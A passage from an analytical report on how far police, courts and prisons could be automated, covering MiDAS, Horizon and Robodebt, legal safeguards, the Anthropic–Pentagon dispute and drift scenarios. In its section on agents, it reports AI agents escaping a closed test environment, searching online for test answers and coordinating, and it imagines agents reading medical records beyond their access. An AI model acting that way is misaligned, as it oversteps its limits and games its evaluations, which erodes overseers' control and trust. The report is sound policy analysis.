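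Michigan's MiDAS came closest to full automation. It found discrepancies between what workers and employers had reported, ruled that the worker had committed fraud, and set a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In a second group, where staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. Michigan stopped the automatic findings four months after the first federal lawsuit, but the state's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could claim damages.

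From 1999, Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the tills of local post offices. The Post Office, not the software, treated the shortfalls as theft, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself. In 2003 an IT expert in a civil case concluded that the system was defective, and the Post Office settled out of court. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven postmasters' stories in 2009. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office brought in outside accountants, who reported problems with Horizon in 2013, and its prosecutions had ended by about 2015. A group of 555 postmasters did not win in the High Court until 2019. Parliament passed a law to clear most of the remaining victims at once only after a television drama in January 2024. Fujitsu's European head apologised that month and accepted that the company had a moral duty to help pay compensation.

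In every case the harm continued after somebody competent had pointed out the cause, for four months in Michigan and about twelve years in Britain. People outside the agency eventually stopped it each time. Ending the practice was easier than replacing the software. Michigan was still using MiDAS in 2022, when it chose a company to replace the system. The Post Office tried and failed to move off Horizon, and branches were still running it in 2025, a decade after the prosecutions ended.

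The remedies also depended on what the state had taken. Australia could refund the money it had collected, with interest. Britain could clear a postmistress's name but could not return the months she had spent in prison. A similar fault in automated sentencing would also do damage that no later court could undo.

### If the courts were automated too

Lawsuits helped stop Robodebt and MiDAS, and a court's change of mind helped in the Netherlands. The postmasters' case came too late to stop the prosecutions, though it opened the way to clearing their names. But human courts had also helped keep two of the four systems going. English judges and juries convicted postmasters based on Horizon's figures, because English law presumes a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't. The Dutch administrative court applied a harsh rule for years before deciding that the law had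 never required it.

An AI judge would probably have done the same at first. The models in the Chicago experiments followed a stated rule more closely than federal judges did, and the stated rule in both countries favoured the agency. The Dutch judges abandoned their interpretation after years of reporting and argument outside the courtroom. A system that applied precedent perfectly would have kept the old interpretation until someone changed its instructions, and in an automated court that could be the same government that was claiming the disputed debts.

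On the other hand, members of the Australian tribunal each saw a handful of debts, and an AI system that read every appeal could have detected within weeks that the same arithmetic was behind thousands of them. But it would have had to check the government's method for faults as well as decide individual cases.

Human judges also have an advantage in finding such faults because they differ from one another. Suppose 400 people challenge a debt and each judge has only a 2% chance of seeing the flaw in the method. If the judges think independently, at least one is almost certain to see it. If one model decides all 400 cases and misses the flaw, it is likely to miss it every time. A model with a 90% chance of seeing the flaw would easily beat any single judge, but there would still be a 10% chance that it missed the flaw and everyone lost. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*,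 Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that independent judges may choose AI tools for themselves, but worry about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary. The calculation supports their concern, although in Robodebt several tribunal members did see the flaw and it made no difference until a ruling became public.

Lock-in would affect the courts too. A state that replaced most of its judges with an AI system and then found a fault in it would need judges to hear the complaint and take over cases during repairs. Losing analysis software for a month would slow police investigations, but if the courts stopped for a month, the state would have no lawful way to extend or review a suspect's detention, so the pressure to keep a faulty system running would be very strong.

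Journalists and public inquiries can work without human judges, but they need people who will talk and documents they can obtain. Robodebt's victims reached the press by themselves, and the Royal Commission could question the officials who had received the legal advice, though several could not remember what they had done with it. A complete log of an automated system would have been better evidence than their memories, if somebody outside the government could order its release. In the Horizon case, it took a High Court judge to get the Post Office to hand over Fujitsu's list of known errors.

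## Which laws and safeguards stand in the way, and would they hold?

The judge in the Horizon case had the legal power to make the Post Office hand over its list of errors. Other laws limit what police, courts and prisons may leave to machines. Such limits can fail in two ways. Officials who are short of money can keep to the wording of a rule while gradually ceasing to do the work it requires, for example by signing off on decisions without reviewing them. Or a government that wants the limit gone can repeal, reinterpret or ignore it.

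### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it forbids | What it allows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Most other police and court AI, with duties that start in December 2027 | The European Parliament and the member states together |
| EU directive on police data | Harmful decisions by machine alone, unless a law permits them | Level four, under a law that gives people a right to human intervention | Any member state can pass such a law |
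| British data law since 2025 | Most decisions by machine alone that use sensitive data | Other decisions by machine alone, if people can ask for a human | Parliament, and ministers on what counts as human involvement |
| India's draft court rules | Judgments by AI alone; risk scores | Translation, research, summaries, scheduling | Senior judges, or Parliament through a conflicting law |
| China's 2022 court policy | AI replacing the judge | Advice to the judge | The Supreme People's Court |
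| US Constitution | Convicting someone of a serious crime without a jury, unless the defendant agrees | Scores and drafts that advise a judge | The Supreme Court by interpretation, or an amendment |
| US federal AI memo | High-impact AI in federal agencies without tests, human oversight and a route of appeal | Waivers, and anything state or local police do | The White House |
| US state and city rules on armed robots | Armed police drones or robots, in some places | Whatever no rule covers | Legislatures and city councils |

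### Europe's oversight duty has not started

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using AI to assess how likely a person is to offend if the assessment rests only on profiling or personality traits. They may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Catalonia's RisCanvi probably falls outside the ban, because it scores convicted people using interviews and prison records. A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding a few relevant facts to a profiling tool.

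The Act classes many other police and court uses as high-risk, including tools that assess the reliability of evidence and tools that help a judge apply the law to the facts. These uses are legal but subject to duties. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand, override and stop it, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision in court must remain human, but the preamble isn't binding.

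None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review (2026) reports. The stated reason was that companies needed technical standards to work from, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two new bans. Still, police forces have gained 16 months to buy systems and form habits before anyone can demand proper oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

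Under an older European rule, a 2016 directive on police data, a machine alone may not make a decision that harms someone unless a law authorises it and gives that person at least the right to human intervention. On the delegation scale, this rules out level five but lets any parliament choose level four.

In 2023 the EU's top court made it harder to satisfy the parallel rule for other organisations by having a person rubber-stamp an automated result. A German credit agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If judges applied that reasoning to police, the score that Spanish officers accept 95% of the time might also count as an automated decision.

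Britain, by contrast, allows most decisions by machine alone under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, provided that people are told about them, can contest them and can get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can also decide by regulation which cases have "meaningful human involvement". This power is the law's weakest point, because a government under pressure could declare a one-minute review meaningful without passing a new act.

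A European government that wanted to repeal the AI Act would need the support of most other member states, but it could disobey the Act instead. Poland was fined up to €1 million a day from 2021 for defying the EU's top court over a disciplinary body for judges, and made only partial concessions until voters replaced the government. The Act also exempts AI used only for national security, so a ministry could try to classify a surveillance system that way.

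### Courts that write their own limits

In June, India's Supreme Court published a detailed draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). It would ban judgments reached by algorithm alone. It would also ban AI risk scores for bail, flight risk, reoffending or the credibility of witnesses, which would rule out scores like those American judges see every day. A chief justice could relax most of the rules for a particular court or system, but not these bans, which the draft calls "absolute and non-derogable".

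Other parts of the draft push courts towards using more AI. Courts must actively look for chances to use it, and anyone who refuses a tool must give written reasons. The officer responsible for a tool may skip checking its output if they give written reasons. Judges must review anything AI produces on a verdict or sentence, but the draft sets no minimum time for this and no test of whether they catch mistakes. With 56 million cases waiting, officers could soon be skipping checks routinely and giving a stock reason each time.

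Parliament could also undo the draft's "absolute" bans with an ordinary statute, subject to the constitution, because any other law on the subject prevails if the two conflict. The draft is not yet in force, and each chief justice would choose the starting date for the courts below. In late November a former chief justice, D. Y. Chandrachud, was still asking for changes, including a way for litigants to challenge AI errors and audits by independent experts, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. The draft keeps audits in-house and forbids giving source code to outsiders.

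Chandrachud also described an Indian trial court that relied on four nonexistent Supreme Court judgments. The Supreme Court called that misconduct. He thought subtler errors were worse: "A real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check." The High Court in Gujarat has avoided the problem by barring AI from judicial reasoning and from preparing judgments, as Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. That rule is easier to enforce than a duty to check, but it prevents most of the time savings AI could offer.

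China has the bluntest rule. A 2022 Supreme People's Court policy makes AI part of the judicial process but bars it from replacing judges, however advanced the technology becomes. The court can withdraw that policy. Chinese judges already answer to the Communist Party, so the government has little reason to replace them, and the rule has never been tested by a government that wanted to.

### Juries, memos and armed robots in the United States

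The right to a jury is probably the strongest obstacle to automated justice anywhere. In the United States, the government can't convict a person who contests a serious charge unless twelve or so citizens agree, and removing that right would take the approval of two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states. But more than nine in ten American convictions come from guilty pleas. In those cases, software could shape the charges, the evidence summary and the plea offer without a jury reviewing any of them.

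Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes someone's liberty or property, is more flexible. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, tells judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. A cheap AI system that made fewer mistakes than officials could do well on that test. For now, courts still require a judge. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence.

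Rules for federal agencies are much easier to change. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires tests, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" AI, which includes many law-enforcement uses. But agencies can waive these requirements, and the memo replaced one that the previous administration had issued only a year earlier. Ansari's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* argues that recent federal guidance also fails to address searches by AI. The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures still applies, but somebody has to bring a case to enforce it.

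No national law in the United States settles whether police may arm robots. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, according to the Policing Project. San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal police robots in 2022 but reversed the decision about a week later after a severe backlash (Lartey, 2022). By the end of 2017, eight states had barred police from using armed drones, according to The Verge Today.

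California's attempts to go further have failed. Both chambers voted unanimously in 2024 to ban armed robots, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he wanted officers to be able to use robotic force, for example against barricaded armed suspects, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones*. A follow-up, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), failed in February 2026. Californian police still need their local governing body's approval before they acquire any armed vehicle.

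A Massachusetts bill passed the state's House by 155 votes to 1 and was before a Senate committee in July 2026. It would ban armed robots, and the use of any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. According to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), police could still use robots for bomb disposal or against an imminent threat, but would have to report on their use. These exceptions would apply whether a person or a program decides to use force. In New York, one bill would exempt police from a similar ban, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another, listed in Legilist's *S 3049* (2025), would ban police from using armed robots at all.

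A flat ban on armed robots should be hard to erode, because anyone can see whether a robot is carrying a weapon. An exception for emergencies is harder to keep narrow, since the police are the first to decide what counts as an emergency.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits in its contract. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

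When the talks broke down, the administration ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to Urwin (2026). On 3 March the Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work.

The courts split over the two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. The statute behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Fortune (2026).

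On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers interference by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's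 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Meanwhile, the designation remains in effect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

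Anthropic's terms kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but they could not stop the Pentagon from doing the same things with another company's model. The penalty also gave every other supplier a reason to sign without conditions. Contract terms can therefore deny a determined government one product, but they don't limit what it does with others.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument. According to S&P Global, it said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national emergency. A firm that can block mass surveillance can also block a lawful rescue, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Relying on suppliers to restrain the state should worry people who fear that suppliers will gain power over it.

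Police suppliers' promises look weaker still, since companies can drop them without government pressure. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers pledged not to arm their machines. But according to the digital rights group EFF, the head of Skydio, a leading seller of police drones, has since said that his company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such bans "ultimately misguided". Axon paused a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools after a backlash, but EFF reports that another company planned school trials in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, using drones that can ram a gunman or shoot irritants at him.

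### Machines that refuse

Another approach is to build the limit into the model. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, especially those doing government work, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever gives the orders and break the law when it helps. It also argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without treating them as persons.

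Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists three open questions: which laws the agents should follow, how they should judge whether an action is likely illegal, and which jobs the requirement should cover. It also suggests a narrower requirement, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. But a president in a crisis would surely claim to be defending the constitution.

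Law-following AI should hold up well under cost pressure, because a model can keep refusing unlawful requests without tiring, as a human reviewer does after 5,000 correct drafts. Wrong refusals are a bigger problem, because each one gives the customer a reason to ask for a looser model. The appeals court in Washington counted Claude's refusals towards its finding that Anthropic was a risk. On that reading, an agency could blacklist a supplier because its model refused orders.

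A government whose AI system refuses unlawful orders can buy a different model or retrain the one it has. The safeguard lasts only if a statute requires models to refuse and someone outside the executive tests each new version with unlawful orders before it goes into service. Even then, developers can't be sure that a model that refuses in tests will also refuse in a real emergency.

Tokson would limit the machine's actions rather than its judgement. American law lets officers use deadly force partly because they are human and may be in danger. A robot is property, so he argues that it should never use deadly force to protect itself. If it might have to kill to save a bystander, a human operator should normally control the force manually. He would also sharply limit non-deadly force, because fear, pain and confusion often excuse an officer's mistakes and a robot feels none of them. He also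 argues that courts should rethink, for robots, the pat-downs and car searches they now allow for officers' safety.

One proposal would let police search camera footage only after someone has reported a crime, perhaps only a serious one, and would stop the software from generating crime reports by itself. Civilian boards could decide which offences AI may police. These limits would help prevent selective enforcement, because police could not search a city's cameras for an offence by someone they already disliked.

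Tokson's rule on self-defence is clear enough that it would be hard to weaken gradually, and a court could apply it to a single incident. His limits on camera searches would come under more pressure, because companies already sell software that flags suspicious behaviour. All of his proposals depend on the government obeying judges.

### Records, suppliers and people in reserve

Forethought would require agencies to log all their use of AI and would make the logs federal records. It also wants software that automatically flags suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Contracts now often forbid the supplier to keep any data, so the supplier can't see abuse. Police logs would contain victims' names and informants' details, so the public could see summaries at most. But an outside body with the full log could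 see a pattern of prosecuting opponents that can't be seen in any single file.

Logs are cheap to keep, so governments are unlikely to drop them to save money. Reading them costs more, and the flagging software helps only if the outside body has staff to follow up. If the government is hostile, the outside body needs its own copy of the log. If it receives each entry as it is made, the government can still stop sending entries, but the gap would be a warning. The log would not stop an order that was already being carried out.

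Buying from several suppliers helps protect a government against faults, price rises and hidden loyalties to one company. But it also makes it easier for a government to get obedient machines, because if one supplier refuses a request, the government can ask another. Suppliers restrain the government only if they all refuse the same thing, which a law could require. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could also individually pledge to keep to shared red lines, because an agreement between their employers might break competition law.

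A trained human reserve would address the loss of skills. India's draft comes closest to requiring one, since each High Court would have to keep a fall-back plan and test it regularly. But the plan may rely on "manual or alternative means", which could include a second AI tool.

Suppose the imaginary court in which 100 judges decided 100,000 small claims a year automates but keeps 20 judges, who decide a random 20,000 claims from scratch each year. They stay in practice, their decisions measure the machine's error rate, and if the system fails they can take the most urgent fifth of the work. Keeping them reduces the saving in judges by a fifth. A treasury would see 20 judges doing work that a machine does almost for free, so this reserve would be an early target for cuts. A statute could prevent this by suspending the machine's authority whenever the reserve falls below 20, which would make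 the cut cost more than it saved. A government that wanted to remove the judges would first have to repeal that law publicly.

For machines that can use force, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise an action, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and restricting where the machines can operate. Suppose three officials must approve, and each has a 30% chance of approving a given unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three approve less than 3% of the time. If the ruler picks them for loyalty and each has a 90% chance of approving, the order goes through 73% of the time, so the power to appoint matters more than the number of officials. The rule could also delay lawful orders in emergencies. If each official is out of reach 5% of the time, about one lawful order in seven has to wait.

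| Safeguard | Against slow drift | Against a government that wants it gone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Weak until the duties start, then untested | Fairly strong: one state can't repeal it, but can defy it |
| Rules on decisions by machine alone | Weak, unless courts look behind the signature | Weak: an ordinary law can permit them |
| India's draft court bans | Fair | Fair against ministers, weak against Parliament |
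| Jury trial | Strong for trials, no help with guilty pleas | Strong while courts function |
| Federal AI memo | Weak | None |
| Flat bans on armed police robots | Strong | Weak: the same legislature can repeal them |
| Suppliers' contract terms | Weak | Weak |
| Law-following AI | Fairly strong | Weak, unless outsiders test each version |
| Tokson's limits on force | Fairly strong | As strong as the courts |
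| Logs copied to an outside body | Strong if someone reads them | Fair: they expose abuse but don't stop it |
| Several suppliers | Fair | Weak |
| Human reserve written into law | Strong | Fair |
| Several people must authorise force | Fair | Strong only if the ruler can't appoint them |

### What Congress could do

The main bills on advanced AI before the US Congress would do little to stop the government from automating policing, courts and prisons. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would restrain the companies that build AI but leave the government largely free to buy and use it. Because the Commerce Department answers to the president, the power to block models could even give the government more leverage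 over a supplier whose models refuse its orders.

Forethought thinks the annual defence and intelligence bills offer a better chance of passing new rules. Congress has to pass these bills, so a provision on surveillance or autonomous weapons is easier to pass in one of them than as a separate law. Forethought also expected that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would have more reason to oversee him, and Democrats take over both houses in January 2027. It concedes that such rules could slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to keep up with foreign rivals. But the annual bills mostly cover the military and intelligence agencies. Most American police work for cities, counties and states, so Congress would have to attach any limits on them to federal grants or leave the matter to the fifty state legislatures.

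## What would the path to full automation look like, and how likely is it?

A country could end up with automatic police or courts without anyone deciding that it should. The pressures described so far suggest four routes: a backlog that never clears, a target set by a leader, an emergency that suspends the normal rules, and a ruler who replaces staff he distrusts. On each route, machines take over detecting offences, deciding cases, carrying out decisions and hearing appeals in a different order.

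| | Drift under backlog | Target from the top | Emergency | Distrustful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More cases than staff can handle | A leader sets a deadline | War, epidemic or mass unrest | Officers refuse an order or join a coup |
| Order in which steps reach level four | Detecting, carrying out, deciding, appeals | Simple decisions, carrying out, detecting, appeals | Detecting and deciding, then carrying out; appeals lapse | Detecting, then carrying out; the ruler decides and appeals lapse |
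| Last human to leave | The appeal judge | The official who signs decisions that could ruin someone | The guard at the checkpoint | The technician |
| What it needs | Digital files and a willing legislature | Money, good records and obedient ministries | A system that is already running | Machines that can use force, and someone to supply them |
| Where it most likely stalls | The vote to drop the judge's signature | Ministers meet the target with easy services | The emergency ends | Machines can't make arrests |

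Drift requires the least, because nobody has to want automation and managers only have to want a shorter queue next year. It can also reinforce itself through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for a job because they expect machines to take it over. If law students expect there to be no human judges in twenty years, the shortage of judges will get worse long before software can replace them.

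Automation happens faster when a government sets a target for it. The closest real example is the United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of federal operations to AI agents within two years. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) lists the plan as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. Under a deadline, ministries would start with simple decisions such as permits, which one reform can move from level two to level four. Policing and courts would come later, if at all, because mistakes there are more serious and easier services count just as much towards the target.

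In an emergency, a government can suspend appeals, which turns a level-four system into a level-five one without any change to the software. It can't build a new system in a few weeks, so it has to use one it already runs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave people coloured health codes, and guards turned away anyone whose code was red. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red while customers were trying to protest over frozen savings. After an outcry, the authorities punished five officials, and China largely dropped the codes that December. Other emergency powers have lasted longer. In 2017, France wrote several powers from its 2015 state of emergency into ordinary law.

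A distrustful ruler would start with surveillance, which he can already buy, and then need machines that can use force. Suppliers might refuse him, though perhaps not for long. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2024 and kept them when it expanded the contract in July 2025. That autumn, an undersecretary decided the limits were too onerous. Robotics is the bigger obstacle, since even Singapore's police humanoids have no planned jobs that involve holding a person. For now, such a ruler would probably settle for automated surveillance and a small armed guard.

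### Drift in an invented country

Velland is an invented country of ten million people. Its figures and dates illustrate how drift could work and are not a forecast.

In 2027 Velland has 600 judges for minor cases such as unpaid fines, small debts and tenancy disputes. Each has 1,500 hours a year for deciding cases. They finish 600,000 cases a year, but 630,000 arrive, and 300,000 are already waiting.

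| Year | Judges | Cases or appeals they decide | Time for each | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 600 | 600,000 cases | 90 minutes | Judges |
| 2030 | 600 | 900,000 cases | 60 minutes | Software drafts, judges sign |
| 2034 | 480 | 960,000 cases | 45 minutes | Software drafts, judges sign |
| 2038 | 360 | 1,350,000 cases | 24 minutes | Software drafts, judges sign |
| 2042 | 280 | 150,000 appeals | 168 minutes | Software decides, judges hear appeals |
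| 2046 | 120 | 240,000 appeals | 45 minutes | Software decides and drafts appeal rulings |
| 2050 | 60 | 300,000 appeals | 18 minutes | Software decides and drafts appeal rulings |

The courts buy drafting software in 2029, and within a few years it clears the backlog of cases, so the treasury stops replacing most judges who retire. Landlords and lenders use software to file claims they once thought too small to bother with, and the number of cases keeps rising. In 2033 parliament lets the courts take money straight from a debtor's bank account, so enforcing judgments reaches level four before deciding cases does.

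By 2038, judges complain that they do little but sign rulings. In response, ministers pass a law in 2040 that lets software decide cases and gives everyone a right of appeal to a judge. At first this is an improvement, because the judges have nearly three hours for each appeal. Then the treasury sees how much time they have and offers them early retirement. Companies also start using software to write appeals. By 2050, 60 judges approve 300,000 appeal rulings a year, and many of those judges have never decided a case without a draft.

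Velland is one step short of full automation, because a judge can still refuse to sign. But a government can replace 60 judges much more easily than 600, so a ruler who came to power in 2050 would inherit a system that was already mostly automated. Nobody planned this. Keeping all 600 judges would not have stopped the time per case from falling, because in 2038 they would have had 40 minutes for each case instead of 24, which is still less than half of what they had in 2027.

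Drift would most likely stall at the 2040 law. If a scandal like Robodebt broke in the late 2030s, parliament might vote the law down. Velland would then stay at level two, with hurried judges signing the software's work. Many countries seem more likely to end up there than at full automation.

### The case for decades, not years

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they argue that better models change society only after people have turned them into useful products and organisations have rebuilt their work around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners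 had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs to benefit from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict how people will behave or what will happen to them, including criminal risk scores. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, predicted sepsis well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to spot patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. A crime predictor could go wrong in the same way if it learned from records that officers fill in only after an arrest.

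They also expect people to stay responsible for what machines produce. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan told Mounk that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides such work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that somebody answers for, and he thinks AI mainly shrinks the second part. If courts followed this pattern, software would write the judgment, while people would still work out what the dispute was about and answer for the outcome.

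The pace of AI adoption in 2026 counts against part of this argument. The essay reported that modern methods such as transformers, the technology behind language models, were "nowhere to be found" in these high-stakes predictions. A year and a half later, software in Abu Dhabi was drafting criminal judgments and judges in Los Angeles were trying out a drafting tool. Generative AI entered the courts as a writing tool, which needs less proof beforehand than a new way of predicting crime. In a 2024 survey reported by the ABA Journal, fewer than 10% of courts were using generative AI or planned to within a year. By early 2026, most of the judges in the Northwestern survey had used an AI tool, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

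Better models alone don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because models can improve within months while a court can take years to change a procedure. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called it "strange" that people had warmed to their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5, since their argument never depended on weak models.

The pressures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to restrain poorly controlled AI look weaker when the customer is a state. They point out that the self-driving company Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and that poorly controlled AI makes little business sense. But a police force has no competitors, and the government that buys the system also writes the rules for it. Robodebt, for example, ran for years against the advice of government lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because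 its dynamics are different, and some of the differences, such as secrecy, apply to police surveillance too.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who must approve every decision will either do so without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which would work for small claims if somebody outside the court ran them. Slow change can still be extensive. Velland took 23 years, which fits within their "decades". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035 but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology.

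### Agents that ignore their limits

A system that is accurate on average can still be a bad choice for a prison, because its occasional failures may be impossible to predict. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), therefore assess an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability as well as its accuracy. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent handles a fine in ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make a mistake on nearly one fine in ten.

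Some agents also go beyond what people have allowed them to do. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, as Mounk describes it in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, AI agents escaped a closed test environment and searched the internet for answers to their test problems, with many of them coordinating. His guest, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan, doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival and puts that risk on a par with that of an alien invasion.

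AI agents could cause problems for police long before they endangered humanity. An agent looking for a suspect might search medical records it has no right to see, and a court might then have to throw out the evidence. Limiting each agent's access to what its task requires, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, should help. But an agent that can escape a closed test environment may also get around access limits, so police would need alarms that don't depend on the agent.

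Governments sometimes use unreliable software, though, as Michigan did with MiDAS. So although poor reliability is a good reason not to automate, it is only weak evidence that a government won't.

### What people think of automated government

Wuttke and colleagues tested public reactions in a preregistered experiment, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data. Each of 1,198 people in Britain read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third set included the benefits but added a warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

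| On a seven-point scale | Officials | AI with benefits | AI with benefits and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that people are losing control | 4.14 | About 4.5 | 5.36 to 5.43 |
| Trust in government | 3.21 | 3.71 | Lower than with officials |

When a government used AI well, people trusted it slightly more but still felt less in control. Among those who read the warning about dependence, 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials. Depending on the warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for bail, tax and welfare.

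These results may overstate the resistance that a real government would meet. Only the AI versions included a paragraph about the dangers, which participants read just before answering. Someone who has waited two years for a hearing might also answer differently. Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which early gains win support and the drawbacks become obvious only as AI spreads. If they are right, the backlash in Velland might come after most of the judges had left, and a government can keep its support for longer by advertising the savings and saying little about dependence.

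The historian Jill Lepore is more hopeful. She told Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, that the boom in data centres is making people more aware of the risks and that there is still time to change course.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's coup paper, criticises the theory of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of 2025 notes he calls "very rough". He agrees that a state may neglect its citizens once it no longer needs their work. But he doesn't see how the people who run the state and the leading AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers didn't intend. He would instead expect power to concentrate in a few hands. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less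 likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Since the process would be gradual, people could understand it as it happened and respond with AI's help, perhaps by giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests.

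It makes little difference to a prisoner whether all humans have lost power or a small elite has kept it. Davidson's first objection therefore mostly changes whom we should watch, pointing to the people who control the machines. This fits what police and courts can already automate.

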